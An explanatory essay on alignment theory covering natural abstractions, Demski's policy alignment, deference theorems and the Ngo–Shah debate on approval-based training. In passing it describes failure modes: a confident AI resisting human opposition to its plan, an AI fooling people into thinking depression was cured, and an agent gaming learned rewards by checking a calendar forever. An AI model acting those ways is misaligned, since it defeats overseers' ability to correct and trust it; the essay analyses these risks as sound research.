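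In the second version, each box holds a stone, and the overseer can see the result of any test on either stone. Box A contains a flawless crystal that a laboratory grew last week. Box B contains an ancient stone from a mine, and much of its carbon has turned to graphite. The AI represents each stone by thousands of quantities covering its structure and history, and predicts the result of every test correctly. But it has no single class "diamond", and no clear function of its quantities matches the overseer's use of the word. The overseer learned the word from stones that were both intact crystals and formed in the earth, and has never had to ask which of these properties mattered.

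The AI has to describe the options to the overseer. If it describes how the atoms are arranged, the overseer rates box A at 0.8 and box B at 0.3. If it describes where the stones came from, the ratings are 0.2 and 0.7. Both descriptions are true, but the first leads the AI to choose box A and the second leads it to choose box B.

| What the overseer has to go on | Rating of A | Rating of B | Action taken |
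|---|---|---|---|
| First version: the label | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| First version: the label and one scan | 0.39 | 0.61 | B |
| Second version: the arrangement of atoms | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |
| Second version: the origin of the stones | 0.2 | 0.7 | B |

If the overseer sees both descriptions at once, the AI can't determine the rating by choosing which one to show. The overseer might then rate both boxes at 0.5, unsure whether either stone counts as a diamond. More tests won't resolve this, because a test result changes a probability only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. The stone in box B will have the same weight, colour and hardness whether or not it counts as a diamond, so every result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the rating stays at 0.5.

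The overseer can settle the matter by deciding that structure is what counts, which favors box A. Like the decision about carbon-14 in the diamond maximizer, this is a decision about what to value. Approval may be a reasonable way to make such decisions, since the overseer has to decide about only one stone, and only when the question comes up. But the overseer has to notice the question. Someone who hears only about the stones' origins will approve box B and never learn about the graphite, just as the person looking at pictures never learned about the genocide.

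### Concepts that any good model would contain

The second version assumes that the AI has no counterpart for the overseer's concept. Wentworth doesn't think this is true of every concept. "Tree", for example, refers to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth. An alien with a radically different world model could notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one. The pattern helps with prediction, so it is more than a quirk of the human mind.

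He has since spent much of his time on a general version of this reply, the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a summary for the Topos Institute, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same ones. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separate this claim about minds from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics about redundant information describes the shared concepts.

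A gas in a closed box is the standard example. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. After a short time, an observer who started with even slight uncertainty can use only the energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box to predict how the gas will behave. The same limit applies to a superintelligence as to a person, because it comes from how gases behave.

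Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are a precise version of this idea. We divide what two agents observe into parts $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two separate regions of the gas. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural over those parts if it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation, which means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the parts have in common:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

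The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because once you know the bias, seeing one roll doesn't help you predict the next. The second condition is redundancy, which means that each part is enough to determine $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because you can work out the colour from any patch. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately.

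If the overseer's variable $\Lambda_H$ is natural and the AI's variable $\Lambda_{AI}$ mediates between the same two parts, then $\Lambda_H$ is a function of $\Lambda_{AI}$. This is because either part alone reveals $\Lambda_H$, so the parts share that information. Everything they share goes through $\Lambda_{AI}$, so $\Lambda_{AI}$ must contain that information too.

The converse also holds. An AI could use all of $X_1$ as its latent variable, since $X_1$ trivially accounts for anything it shares with $X_2$, or it could use all of $X_2$. The overseer's variable is a function of the AI's in both cases only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine the overseer's variable, which is the redundancy condition.

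The result tolerates some imprecision. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000 flips each. The second batch almost determines which side comes up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). The theorem guarantees that for anyone who knows the coin's bias, the average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch is at most about 0.12 bits.

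The theorem is useful for approval because only the overseer's concept has to be natural. The AI's concepts can be strange as long as they fully explain how the parts are related. But the theorem assumes that the overseer and the AI make the same predictions about those parts. In the first version of the box example they don't, so the overseer has to get the AI's evidence before the theorem applies. In the second version they do, and the remaining question is whether "diamond" is natural.

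For ordinary mined stones it might be. A chemist could recognise a diamond from the arrangement of its atoms, a geologist from the rock where it formed, and they would nearly always agree. In Box A, the stone's structure indicates that it is a diamond, but its origin indicates that it is not. Since the two kinds of evidence no longer determine the same variable, the redundancy condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

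*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* notes that all latent variables, including natural ones, belong to a particular environment. A concept that was natural in the world where the overseer learned it can therefore stop being natural after an AI changes that world. This is especially likely if the AI makes new kinds of things.

### How far the work has got

According to Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), natural latents are a major foothold on the problem, and perhaps the only rigorous one so far, but his main effort is now finding the next one. The theory can identify what information has to pass between parts of a system, but it is much less useful for determining which ways of representing that information are natural, or what laws relate high-level variables to one another. Wentworth and Lorell understand even less about how patterns in the world come to be represented inside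 a trained neural network. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten people work in the field full-time.

Most of the worked examples are far from human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 essay by the same writer as *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. Even everyday objects can be difficult. A commenter doubts that "chair" is natural, since rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on them.

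Another commenter raises the same doubt about honesty, with the example of an ant trap. Ants carry the poison home as food, so the trap deceives them, but people wouldn't normally call whoever set it dishonest, perhaps because they don't think they are communicating with ants. If honesty makes sense only between agents of roughly equal standing, a superintelligent AI might understand it perfectly and still not think it applied to humans. The overseer would want "honest" to cover the AI's dealings with people, but the concept of honesty most useful to the AI might exclude them.

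Experimental results are more encouraging, though researchers disagree about how to interpret them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a few studies found internal representations to be more alike among powerful AI models than among weak ones. Such findings are part of the background to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable models are converging on a shared representation of the world. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (EPFL, 2026) reports that researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, re-examined the evidence, questioned what the similarity scores meant, and found a more complex picture.

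*An Ontology of Representations*, another 2026 essay, accepts that models are converging but argues that they are converging on the world as human instruments and theories present it. That would weaken the claim that minds of any kind find the same concepts, but it would partly help an overseer, because an AI that gets its concepts from human records is more likely to share the overseer's. This benefit may fade as AI systems learn more from their own experience and less from people.

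*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, from May 2026, compares the convergence of concepts to the evolution of sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because they faced similar pressures. On this view, agreement between minds is real but can depend on how they are built and trained. The essay's main evidence comes from image classifiers. A standard classifier labels ordinary photographs of apples as a person would. But a slight, deliberate change to one of these photographs, which looks to a person like faint noise, can make the classifier label it a toaster with high confidence.

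The essay describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on the same images at several resolutions and required the answers to be consistent. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could also recognise. Turning a cloud into a mountain, for example, meant adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. Human-like concepts could be learned from the data, but ordinary training had not produced them.

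The classifier evidence bears most directly on approval. It shows that two concepts can agree on all the familiar examples and still differ on unfamiliar ones. An overseer can check that an AI means the same thing by "apple", or by "harm", in thousands of ordinary cases. But an agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted rating may consider actions far outside those cases, where its concept of harm can differ from the overseer's.

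### If the hypothesis is true

If the hypothesis is true of everything the overseer values, then some function $g$ turns the AI's latent variables into the overseer's, and Wentworth's third condition becomes much easier to meet. The medieval farmer still can't picture the change to the seed, but the AI can report the change's effects on harvests and health, which the farmer understands.

The other two conditions remain, because Hugh's rating is still his own expectation and goes wrong when he reasons badly or lacks evidence. These mistakes are prediction errors, and since the concepts now carry over, the AI can explain its evidence to him in terms he understands.

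It could also do without his forecasts. With $g$ available, an AI can apply the overseer's utility function to its own predictions and choose the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{AI}[u(g(\Lambda_{AI})) \mid \mathrm{do}(a)]$$

In the first version of the box example, this agent takes box B without waiting for the overseer to see a scan. Demski denies that the overseer should always want an AI to substitute its own beliefs for the overseer's. But if the substitution is acceptable, there is less reason to use approval, because the AI no longer needs the overseer's judgement to predict what an action will do. Somebody would still have to state $u$, and asking for approval might be a good way to learn it.

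The theorem only shows that $g$ exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, which is hard. Designers would then have to train the AI to act on the variable they had found. A commenter on the 2025 update says that an AI can contain a human concept without anyone being able to point to it.

If the hypothesis is true of trees and diamonds but false of honesty and offence, most of Wentworth's argument still holds, because people care at least as much about honesty and offence. One natural abstractions researcher, commenting on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, guesses that "good" as humans understand it is not a natural abstraction, but allows that it might be. The overseer could still rate actions sensibly in familiar situations, where the signs of dishonesty or offence usually appear together. In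 unfamiliar situations, the rating could depend on which signs the AI's description happened to mention.

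## The case for acting on the overseer's beliefs

In *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski argued that an AI would not be perfectly aligned with its overseer even if it could apply the overseer's values to its own forecasts, which are probably better than the overseer's. He thinks a helper should do what the person it helps would prefer it to do, and those preferences depend on the person's beliefs as well as their values.

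### Whose probabilities to use

Like Wentworth, Demski starts with an idealised person, who has a probability function $P_H$ and a utility function $U_H$. The AI is in some epistemic state $e$, which covers what it has observed and worked out, and $R(e)$ is the action it takes in that state. The person would like the AI to follow the rule

$$R(e) = \arg\max_{a_i} \sum_{s \in S} P_H(s \mid R(e) = a_i)\, U_H(s)$$

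where $S$ is the set of possible worlds, each described in full. For each action $a_i$, the formula supposes that the AI takes that action whenever it is in state $e$, and asks how good the person would then expect the world to be. An AI can't calculate this exactly, because it has no direct access to anyone's beliefs or values. Demski calls any attempt to approximate it policy alignment.

He contrasts this with value learning, in which the AI learns the person's utility function but uses its own probabilities, $P_R$:

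$$R(e) = \arg\max_{a_i} \sum_{s \in S} P_R(s \mid R(e) = a_i)\, U_H(s)$$

Demski first called his idea "policy approval", but he worried that the name sounded too much like Christiano's approval-directed agents, which he considers a different proposal despite some similarities. Christiano's agent predicts how its overseer, Hugh, would rate an action. Demski's AI instead works out what is best by Hugh's beliefs and values, even if Hugh could never do the calculation himself. In chess, for example, the AI can search much further ahead and choose moves that an unaided Hugh wouldn't think are good, because Hugh knows the rules and wants to win. But a considered rating can reflect things Hugh learns while he considers, including how the action turned out, whereas Demski's formula judges the AI's whole rule of behaviour by the beliefs Hugh already has.

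### One set of preferences, two sets of beliefs

With the first formula, the AI doesn't have to separate the overseer's beliefs from the overseer's values. Different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choices. Someone who never prepares for floods may think floods are unlikely, or may not much care what happens if there is one.

Demski calls the general version of this ambiguity Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. His essay *Probability is real and value is complex* illustrates it with a traveller who must go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path leads to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5. The traveller thinks the two worlds are equally likely and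 hasn't yet chosen a path, so each of the four combinations has probability 0.25.

Now replace each probability $p$ and utility $v$ with

$$p' = p\left(1 + \tfrac{v}{2}\right), \qquad v' = \frac{v}{1 + v/2}$$

Demski's version plots probability against probability times utility and rotates the plot by 30 degrees. The replacement used here is from the same family of transformations and gives simpler numbers.

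| | First probability | First utility | Second probability | Second utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Going left, overall | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.22 |
| Going right, overall | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.29 |

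Going left is better in both versions, and all the options the traveller could compare have the same order in both. An option with utility $V$ in the first version has utility $V/(1+V/2)$ in the second, which increases with $V$ over this range.

The beliefs are quite different, though. In the first version, the chance of being in Left World is the same whichever path the traveller takes. In the second, it is 2/3 for a traveller who goes left and 2/7 for one who goes right.

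A policy-aligned AI recommends the left path whichever version it has learned, but a value learner needs to know which one is correct. Suppose it has its own evidence and puts the chance of Left World at 30%. With the first set of utilities, going left is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 and going right is worth 0.05, so it recommends the right path. With the second set, going left is worth about −0.27 and going right −0.32, so it recommends the left path. We can't tell from the traveller's preferences which recommendation is correct.

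Other evidence might determine a person's probabilities when preferences alone do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Bolker's theorem allows two probability functions to fit the same preferences but differ on which of two propositions is more likely. James Joyce points out that we can determine the probabilities by adding information about which propositions the person finds more likely. Richard Bradley gets the same result by including preferences about conditional statements. Leonard Savage's theory derives unique probabilities from preferences alone, but it requires people to have preferences about impossible options, such as one that results in drinking lemonade in hot weather when the day is cold.

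We can ask an overseer about their beliefs. If the traveller says that choosing a path reveals nothing about which world this is, we can reject the second version. Demski agrees that the correlation is weird. His example therefore gives an AI a way to act without separating beliefs from values, but it doesn't make the separation impossible.

*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009) observes that people tend to think beliefs can be wrong but treat values with more respect. It asks whether this division could be an accident of human evolution. If so, the division would be a poor guide to which of a person's attitudes an AI may overrule. A commenter on the essay suggests that the division exists because people who start from similar beliefs can pass on a conclusion without passing on all the evidence for it.

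### A plan the overseer expects to go badly

In Demski's simplest case against value learning, the AI and the overseer have very different priors. The AI's evidence convinces it that a plan will have many good consequences, while the overseer expects many bad ones, and there is no time to test who is right. The value learner carries out the plan because its own forecast is favourable, but the policy-aligned AI does not, because the overseer wouldn't want it to.

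Demski accepts that a value learner might have set up safeguards against reaching such a serious disagreement with no time left to resolve it, since people want to be involved in big decisions about their future. But he still thinks the policy-aligned AI does the right thing. A value learner that is confident in its plan can treat human opposition as a mistake and resist it, while an equally confident policy-aligned AI can still give way if it thinks people would want it to do so on principle. Demski adds that it won't necessarily think this.

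The overseer's beliefs include beliefs about the AI. If the AI has been right about a hundred similar plans, the overseer may expect this one to go well simply because the AI does. Demski's example therefore requires an overseer who has taken the AI's record into account and still expects the plan to fail.

Demski also gives an example in which the AI knows everything the overseer knows and more. Suppose a reliable predictor called Omega offers a bet on a distant digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone it predicts would have paid the $100 if the digit were odd. An overseer who doesn't know the digit would like the AI to be the kind of agent that pays, since the bet is worth $4,950 on average. But the AI has a million digits of pi in memory and knows that this one is odd, so it refuses to pay.

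This example depends on updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that looked best from a fixed starting point, whatever it has learned since. Demski's formula uses the overseer's beliefs as that starting point. He says he accepts policy alignment only as far as he accepts updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely". The example of the disputed plan is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the theory.

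### The winning lottery ticket

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Policy Alignment*. Suppose an AI knows the winning lottery numbers, perhaps from a very complex simulation, but can't explain this to its owner. Shah thinks it should buy the ticket, even though the owner, who doesn't know the ticket will win, would rather it didn't.

Demski replied that it depends on what the owner thinks of the AI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ticket costs $2 and has a one in ten million chance of winning $1 million, so to the owner it is worth 10 cents. But the owner is judging the rule of buying a ticket whenever the AI becomes certain that it will win. Suppose the owner believes that the AI would recognise any winning ticket, but would also become certain about 1% of losing ones. A ticket the AI is certain about then has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of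 winning, so it is worth about $10 and the owner wants the AI to buy it. If the owner believes the figure is 10% instead of 1%, the ticket is worth about $1 and the owner does not want the AI to buy it.

Demski accepts that a policy-aligned AI gives up a million dollars if its owner is wrong to distrust it. He thinks it makes no sense, from our point of view, to build an AI that acts in ways we have good reason to consider unreliable. Even if an AI somehow had perfectly accurate beliefs, people would have no reason to trust it unless it could explain them, and they might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and shut it down. Shah said he would be happy with an AI that had perfect beliefs and the right utility function, whether or not it could justify them to anyone.

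Shah judges the AI by its results, while Demski judges it by whether people have good grounds to trust it. Shah's standard seems right for judging an AI after the fact, but designers have to choose before they know the results, so they can only go by their own view of how reliable the AI will be. Shah largely agreed on the practical question and said he generally favoured approaches like Demski's.

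A related objection is that human beliefs are unreliable. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes a supervisor who is confused about which button leads to which state. The supervisor may specify a reward that produces the opposite of what they want, and no reward they would accept as correct will produce the right outcome. Policy alignment doesn't remove this mistake. If the supervisor is sure of their belief about the buttons and doesn't trust the AI's opinion, a policy-aligned AI will press the wrong one.

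Demski thinks the objection is partly right, but also thinks that people's beliefs include ways to improve on them. If the overseer trusts some learning algorithm more than their own judgement, the AI can run the algorithm and use its output. It can also solve a planning problem with a method the overseer trusts, and avoid one the overseer expects to exploit loopholes in the problem. Demski acknowledges that the overseer may trust the wrong method.

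The AI also needs beliefs of its own to estimate the overseer's, and these could be as mistaken about the overseer as about anything else. Demski considers this less serious, since the AI uses its own beliefs only to estimate $P_H$ and $U_H$. It can therefore go wrong only by misjudging what people believe or want. If it knows that people would strongly oppose a plan, it won't carry it out, however good it thinks the plan is.

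### When to hand over a decision

If the overseer trusts the AI's beliefs enough, it might as well use them directly. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give an exact account of how much trust this takes. They consider a principal who follows the rules of probability, maximises expected utility, and is unsure what an agent believes. If the two have the same values, the principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if the principal totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that

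$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$. Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the principal's expectation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the agent's. In words, if the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least $t$, the principal then expects it to be at least $t$ too. The theorem comes from Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, a paper on when to defer to experts who aren't certain that they deserve it.

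In a small example, the world is in state $a$ or state $b$, and the principal thinks they are equally likely. In state $a$, the agent assigns probability 0.8 to $a$, and in state $b$, it assigns probability 0.9 to $b$. The principal has to bet on one state, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. A principal who chooses alone expects 0. The agent would choose correctly in either state, so handing over the decision is worth 1.

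Total trust is rare because it has to cover every quantity. Handing over every decision requires even more if the agent's values might also differ from the principal's. After learning what the agent believes and wants, the principal would have to agree with its preferences among all possible acts. Handing over a limited kind of decision requires much less. *Local Trust* gives the example of a weather service, whose forecasts you should probably use when deciding whether to take an umbrella, but not when buying shares.

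Even then, the overseer can sometimes do better by hearing the agent's forecast and making the decision itself than by handing the decision over. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and an agent who will say either 60% or 40%. The principal considers the agent extremely underconfident, so it would be certain of rain if the agent said 60% and certain of a dry day if the agent said 40%. Someone will offer a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price nobody knows yet. Whatever the price, the principal does at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding without the forecast.

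Suppose the price is 90 cents. The principal, acting alone, would not buy the ticket. Neither would the agent, even when it thinks rain is 60% likely. A policy-aligned AI in the agent's position would buy the ticket whenever its estimate reached 60%, because the principal would want it to follow that rule. The principal expects this rule to earn 10 cents half the time, and the other two approaches to earn nothing.

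Demski's formula picks the best rule for using the agent's forecast, judged by the principal's own beliefs. But the principal may be wrong about the agent. If the agent's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, buying at 90 cents loses 30 cents on average, and a value learner would have avoided the loss.

The theorem is about prediction errors. It assumes that the principal and the agent assign probabilities to the same events, so an overseer can't use it to decide whether to trust an AI that has no concept of rain.

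### Depression and ghosts

An overseer may be unable to imagine some of the things an AI could do. Demski recognised in 2018 that $e$ could include a large stream of data that people can't understand, and that $P_H$ might leave out important possibilities. He suggested that the AI choose among compact descriptions of its policy. He wasn't satisfied with this, because people might still not understand a policy written as a computer program, and it isn't clear what would count as correctly describing it in terms they understand.

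He returned to the problem in 2021 in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a commentary on Wentworth's argument. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose humans could never think of it that way, and an AI modeled only the separate problems and their interactions, with no variable for depression. If people asked the AI to get rid of depression, its detailed knowledge should in theory make it better at this than they are, but nothing in its model would correspond to what they asked for.

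The AI could try to convince people that depression had been cured, which is clearly wrong. It could adopt the human picture, but then it would lose the advantage of having its own. It could look for the best translation between the two, as Wentworth suggests, but there may not be a good one. Demski would like an AI to recognise when there isn't, and fail gracefully instead of settling for the least bad option.

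Demski proposes looking at the problem from the side of the people being helped. They can watch what the AI does, examine how it was designed, and judge whether its estimates of depression track the truth. They may even decide that it understands depression better than they do, as they might with a practising psychiatrist who also had a philosophy degree, a psychology doctorate, and a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. He therefore suggests that AIs should pursue human values using models that people believe are good at tracking what people care about. The AI's estimates have to track the truth as people conceive of it, not people's own estimates, because an AI could make its estimates match theirs by fooling them.

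This improves on making the AI use the human model. It lets the overseer keep the concept and rely on someone else to apply it, as patients do with doctors. But the AI still has to produce something that people can recognise as an estimate of depression, so somebody has to connect its many variables to the single variable people use, and people then judge whether the connection is good. Since hidden variables may not objectively exist, Demski thinks it is up to us to say what would make one model of them more accurate than another.

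People may not trust themselves to say how they should respond if a basic belief of theirs turned out to be false. Demski adapts Wentworth's example of someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. In Demski's version, the members of a society try to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and they explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in terms of what the ghosts want. Then they learn that there are no ghosts. If their beliefs already determine how they would respond, an AI can learn that response and act on it. But they might not know what to do, and might not trust whatever reaction they had.

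They could keep all their old values and drop the explanations. They could give up the values they had justified by ghosts, leaving only physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they could try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. Demski says they need philosophical help to decide how to update, and he considers this the essence of ontology mismatch.

One commenter doubts that this would happen often. Most of a person's motives don't depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would still protect their family. This is probably true of ghosts and of most beliefs that people have given up. It applies less well to an idea like personal identity, because a great many motives depend on it.

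### What counts as the overseer's beliefs

Policy alignment handles some prediction errors without modification. An overseer who knows that the AI forecasts better will want it to use its own forecasts, and under the formula the AI will then do so. The remaining question is whom to trust about what, which people already have to answer when they choose a doctor or check the weather.

The formula also assumes that the overseer has a definite $P_H$, and Demski accepts that people's beliefs are probably incoherent. An AI would have to decide which of a person's beliefs were mistakes, just as a value learner has to decide which of their choices were mistakes. Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", doubted that he would want an AI to use any part of his own $P_H$ uncritically. He would want the AI to find the correct probabilities if probabilities are objective, but might want it to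 use his own if they measure how much he cares about each possible world. Demski replied that philosophical arguments would greatly change the beliefs of someone this uncertain, so an AI acting on those beliefs might put a lot of effort into looking for such arguments. He was not sure that this was enough.

Demski has therefore mostly moved the problem of concepts into the definition of the overseer's beliefs. For the people who lost their ghosts, each of the three reactions gives a different $P_H$ and $U_H$, and choosing among them means choosing what to value. Deciding what would count as tracking depression well is also a choice about what to value. Nobody has to write these choices down in advance, but the AI needs some way to make them before the formula can give it an answer.

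Another commenter on *Policy Alignment* suggests combining the two approaches. The AI would act on its own beliefs but ask for clarification when its choice is too far from what the human would endorse. It would only need to estimate the overseer's beliefs well enough to detect a serious disagreement. This wouldn't help with Demski's disputed plan, where the AI has to decide before anyone can resolve the disagreement.

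## Whether an approval rating is a forecast of outcomes

Christiano advises overseers to rate actions by their expected consequences, but people often approve of things without forecasting anything. A manager may sign an expenses claim because the receipts are attached, without considering what effect the payment will have. If ratings like this were enough to train a capable AI, approval would import much less of the overseer's world model. Wentworth's argument, in which overseers rank actions by what they expect to happen, would then be much weaker.

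Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that such ratings are not enough. He was criticising myopic training, in which an agent learns from the score each action receives and ignores later scores (MONA is a more recent version). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can reward a good result, and the learning algorithm identifies which earlier actions contributed to it. Myopic training has no such step, so whoever scores an action has to predict any benefit that comes much later and include it in the score.

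Ngo's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose designers needed only a simple rule for scoring games. He thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the advantages of each move before they could train the program to make it. Similarly, an overseer who trained an AI to build a rocket in simulation would have to know which nuts and bolts the rocket needed when the AI made them, months before anyone assembled it. Ngo concluded that the overseer has to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin.

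He also warned that myopic training can still produce an agent that thinks more than one step ahead. If the ratings reflect long-term consequences, an agent can predict the ratings well by working out those consequences itself. Suppose one designer rewards an agent for every berry it collects, and another has an overseer approve an agent's actions when she expects them to lead to more berries. If the overseer forecasts well, both agents learn the same behaviour.

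### Turning approvals into rewards

Ngo gave a general form of the berry example. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's approval of action $a$ in state $s$. We want a reward function that would teach an ordinary, far-sighted agent the same behaviour. Such an agent chooses by the optimal action value $q_*(s,a)$, which is the action value when it acts as well as possible from then on. This satisfies

$$q_*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(s',a')\big]$$

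where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. If we put $M$ in place of $q_*$ and solve for the reward, we get

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

We can check this by substituting the reward into the first equation. The two terms containing $\gamma$ cancel and leave $M(s,a)$. When $\gamma$ is below 1 and the ratings are bounded, the equation has only one solution, so $M$ is the optimal action value for this reward.

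The email assistant provides a two-step example, with invented approvals and $\gamma = 0.8$. The assistant first either checks its owner's calendar or immediately proposes a new meeting time. It then takes one more action and the task ends, so nothing is subtracted at the second step.

| Action | Approval | Best approval available next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the calendar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
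| Propose a time at once | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36 |
| After checking: propose a free time | 0.9 | none | 0.9 |
| After checking: propose a busy time | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| After proposing at once: send a correction | 0.3 | none | 0.3 |
| After proposing at once: do nothing | 0.1 | none | 0.1 |

An agent that maximises total reward values checking the calendar at 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.9, and proposing a time immediately at 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.6. These values equal the original approvals, so the agent makes the same choices as one that takes the action with the highest approval.

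The derivation proves that rewards can encourage any behaviour that approvals can. It doesn't prove that approvals are forecasts, because it works for any function $M$. One commenter pointed out that the derivation would work even if the overseer rated actions at random. Ngo's claim about forecasts therefore depends on his other argument, that the overseer has to look ahead for the ratings to be useful.

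The same commenter noted that the reward may have to depend on the action as well as on the state it leads to. Suppose the assistant can get the meeting moved either by giving the real reason or by inventing an illness, and both leave everything else the same. If the owner's approval is 0.9 for the real reason and 0.1 for the lie, the two rewards must also differ by 0.8. A rule that scores only the resulting state would give both actions the same reward, unless the description of the state included how the meeting was moved. Converting approvals into rewards therefore doesn't always show which outcomes are good.

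The derivation also doesn't show that people could give approval and rewards equally well. In the table, proposing a time immediately has twice the reward of checking the calendar, although the owner approves of it less. Few people asked to write down rewards would come up with those numbers. Shah thinks people are better at giving approval than rewards. Ngo thinks this is true mainly of tasks where it is already clear what the agent should do.

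The same mistake can also have a larger effect in rewards than in approvals. Suppose the owner wrongly gives 0.9 instead of 0.1 for doing nothing after a hasty proposal. An agent that follows approvals still checks the calendar first, so it never reaches the point where the mistake matters. If the mistake is in the rewards, proposing a time at once becomes worth 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the agent skips the calendar to collect the mistaken reward. But an owner who made this mistake might also have overrated the hasty proposal itself. Ngo and Shah disagree about how much safer errors in approval are.

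Treating an approval rating as a reward is risky. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) reports that common methods of learning rewards from people tend to give high reward to states where a person merely expects good things to follow. In some environments, an agent trained on such rewards does very badly. In the email example, the owner approves of checking the calendar only because it would help to arrange the meeting, but a system might learn to treat the 0.9 rating as a reward. Checking once and then proposing a free time would bring it 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.62, while checking the calendar forever would bring it 0.9/(1 − 0.8) = 4.5.

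Shah sees little point in converting approvals into rewards. An approval already shows which action deserves credit, so learning to predict approvals is ordinary supervised learning. With rewards, the agent would have to work that out again. Ngo agrees when the conversion is simple. He thinks rewards have an advantage only when the overseer can use them to correct earlier ratings.

### Judging by habit and rule

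Shah agrees that somebody has to predict whether an action will turn out well, since nobody can wait a hundred years to find out. He would rather the overseer did this, perhaps with the agent's help, because we can't yet trust an agent to choose actions by what people consider good. But in his experience, people judge actions mostly by habits and rules of thumb learned over time, and predict consequences only when they have to think about something new. For example, most people reject killing one person to provide organs for five others, and Shah doubts that they usually reach this view by predicting and comparing the outcomes.

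Shah was responding to Ngo, who had said that people think in terms of outcomes by default. Ngo was concerned with AI that finds new strategies, and even Shah says that people start to forecast in new situations. Shah expects that, because people don't know how valuable an unfamiliar action is, they would have to predict what it leads to and decide how good that is before they could rate it. This amounts to working out a reward function in their heads and converting it into action values. Ngo had also said that a way to train an AI to play Go at a superhuman level without valuing outcomes, or without benefiting greatly from seeing them, would be a compelling argument against him. One possibility is to reward good steps of reasoning without asking where they lead, but Ngo thought that would be very hard.

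Shah answered that the overseer can be more capable than the agent. Iterated amplification aims to build such an overseer. In debate, another proposal, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and the judge and one debater can together oversee the other. The agent can then surpass any human and still be less capable than its overseer. It can also find strategies new to everyone, provided the overseer would eventually have thought of them. Shah conceded that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences. Ngo said he had also been thinking mainly of overseers more intelligent than the agent, and that the answer depended on what happens during amplification.

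Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, offered imitation as a counterexample. The overseer works out what it would do, and training rewards the agent for coming close to that, so nobody has to predict what the agent's action will lead to. Ngo thought this a reasonable point but didn't expect imitation to compete with other methods. Shah observed that the overseer presumably chooses its own actions because it thinks they serve its long-term goals. In that case the overseer still forecasts outcomes, but does so when choosing its own action, before the agent acts.

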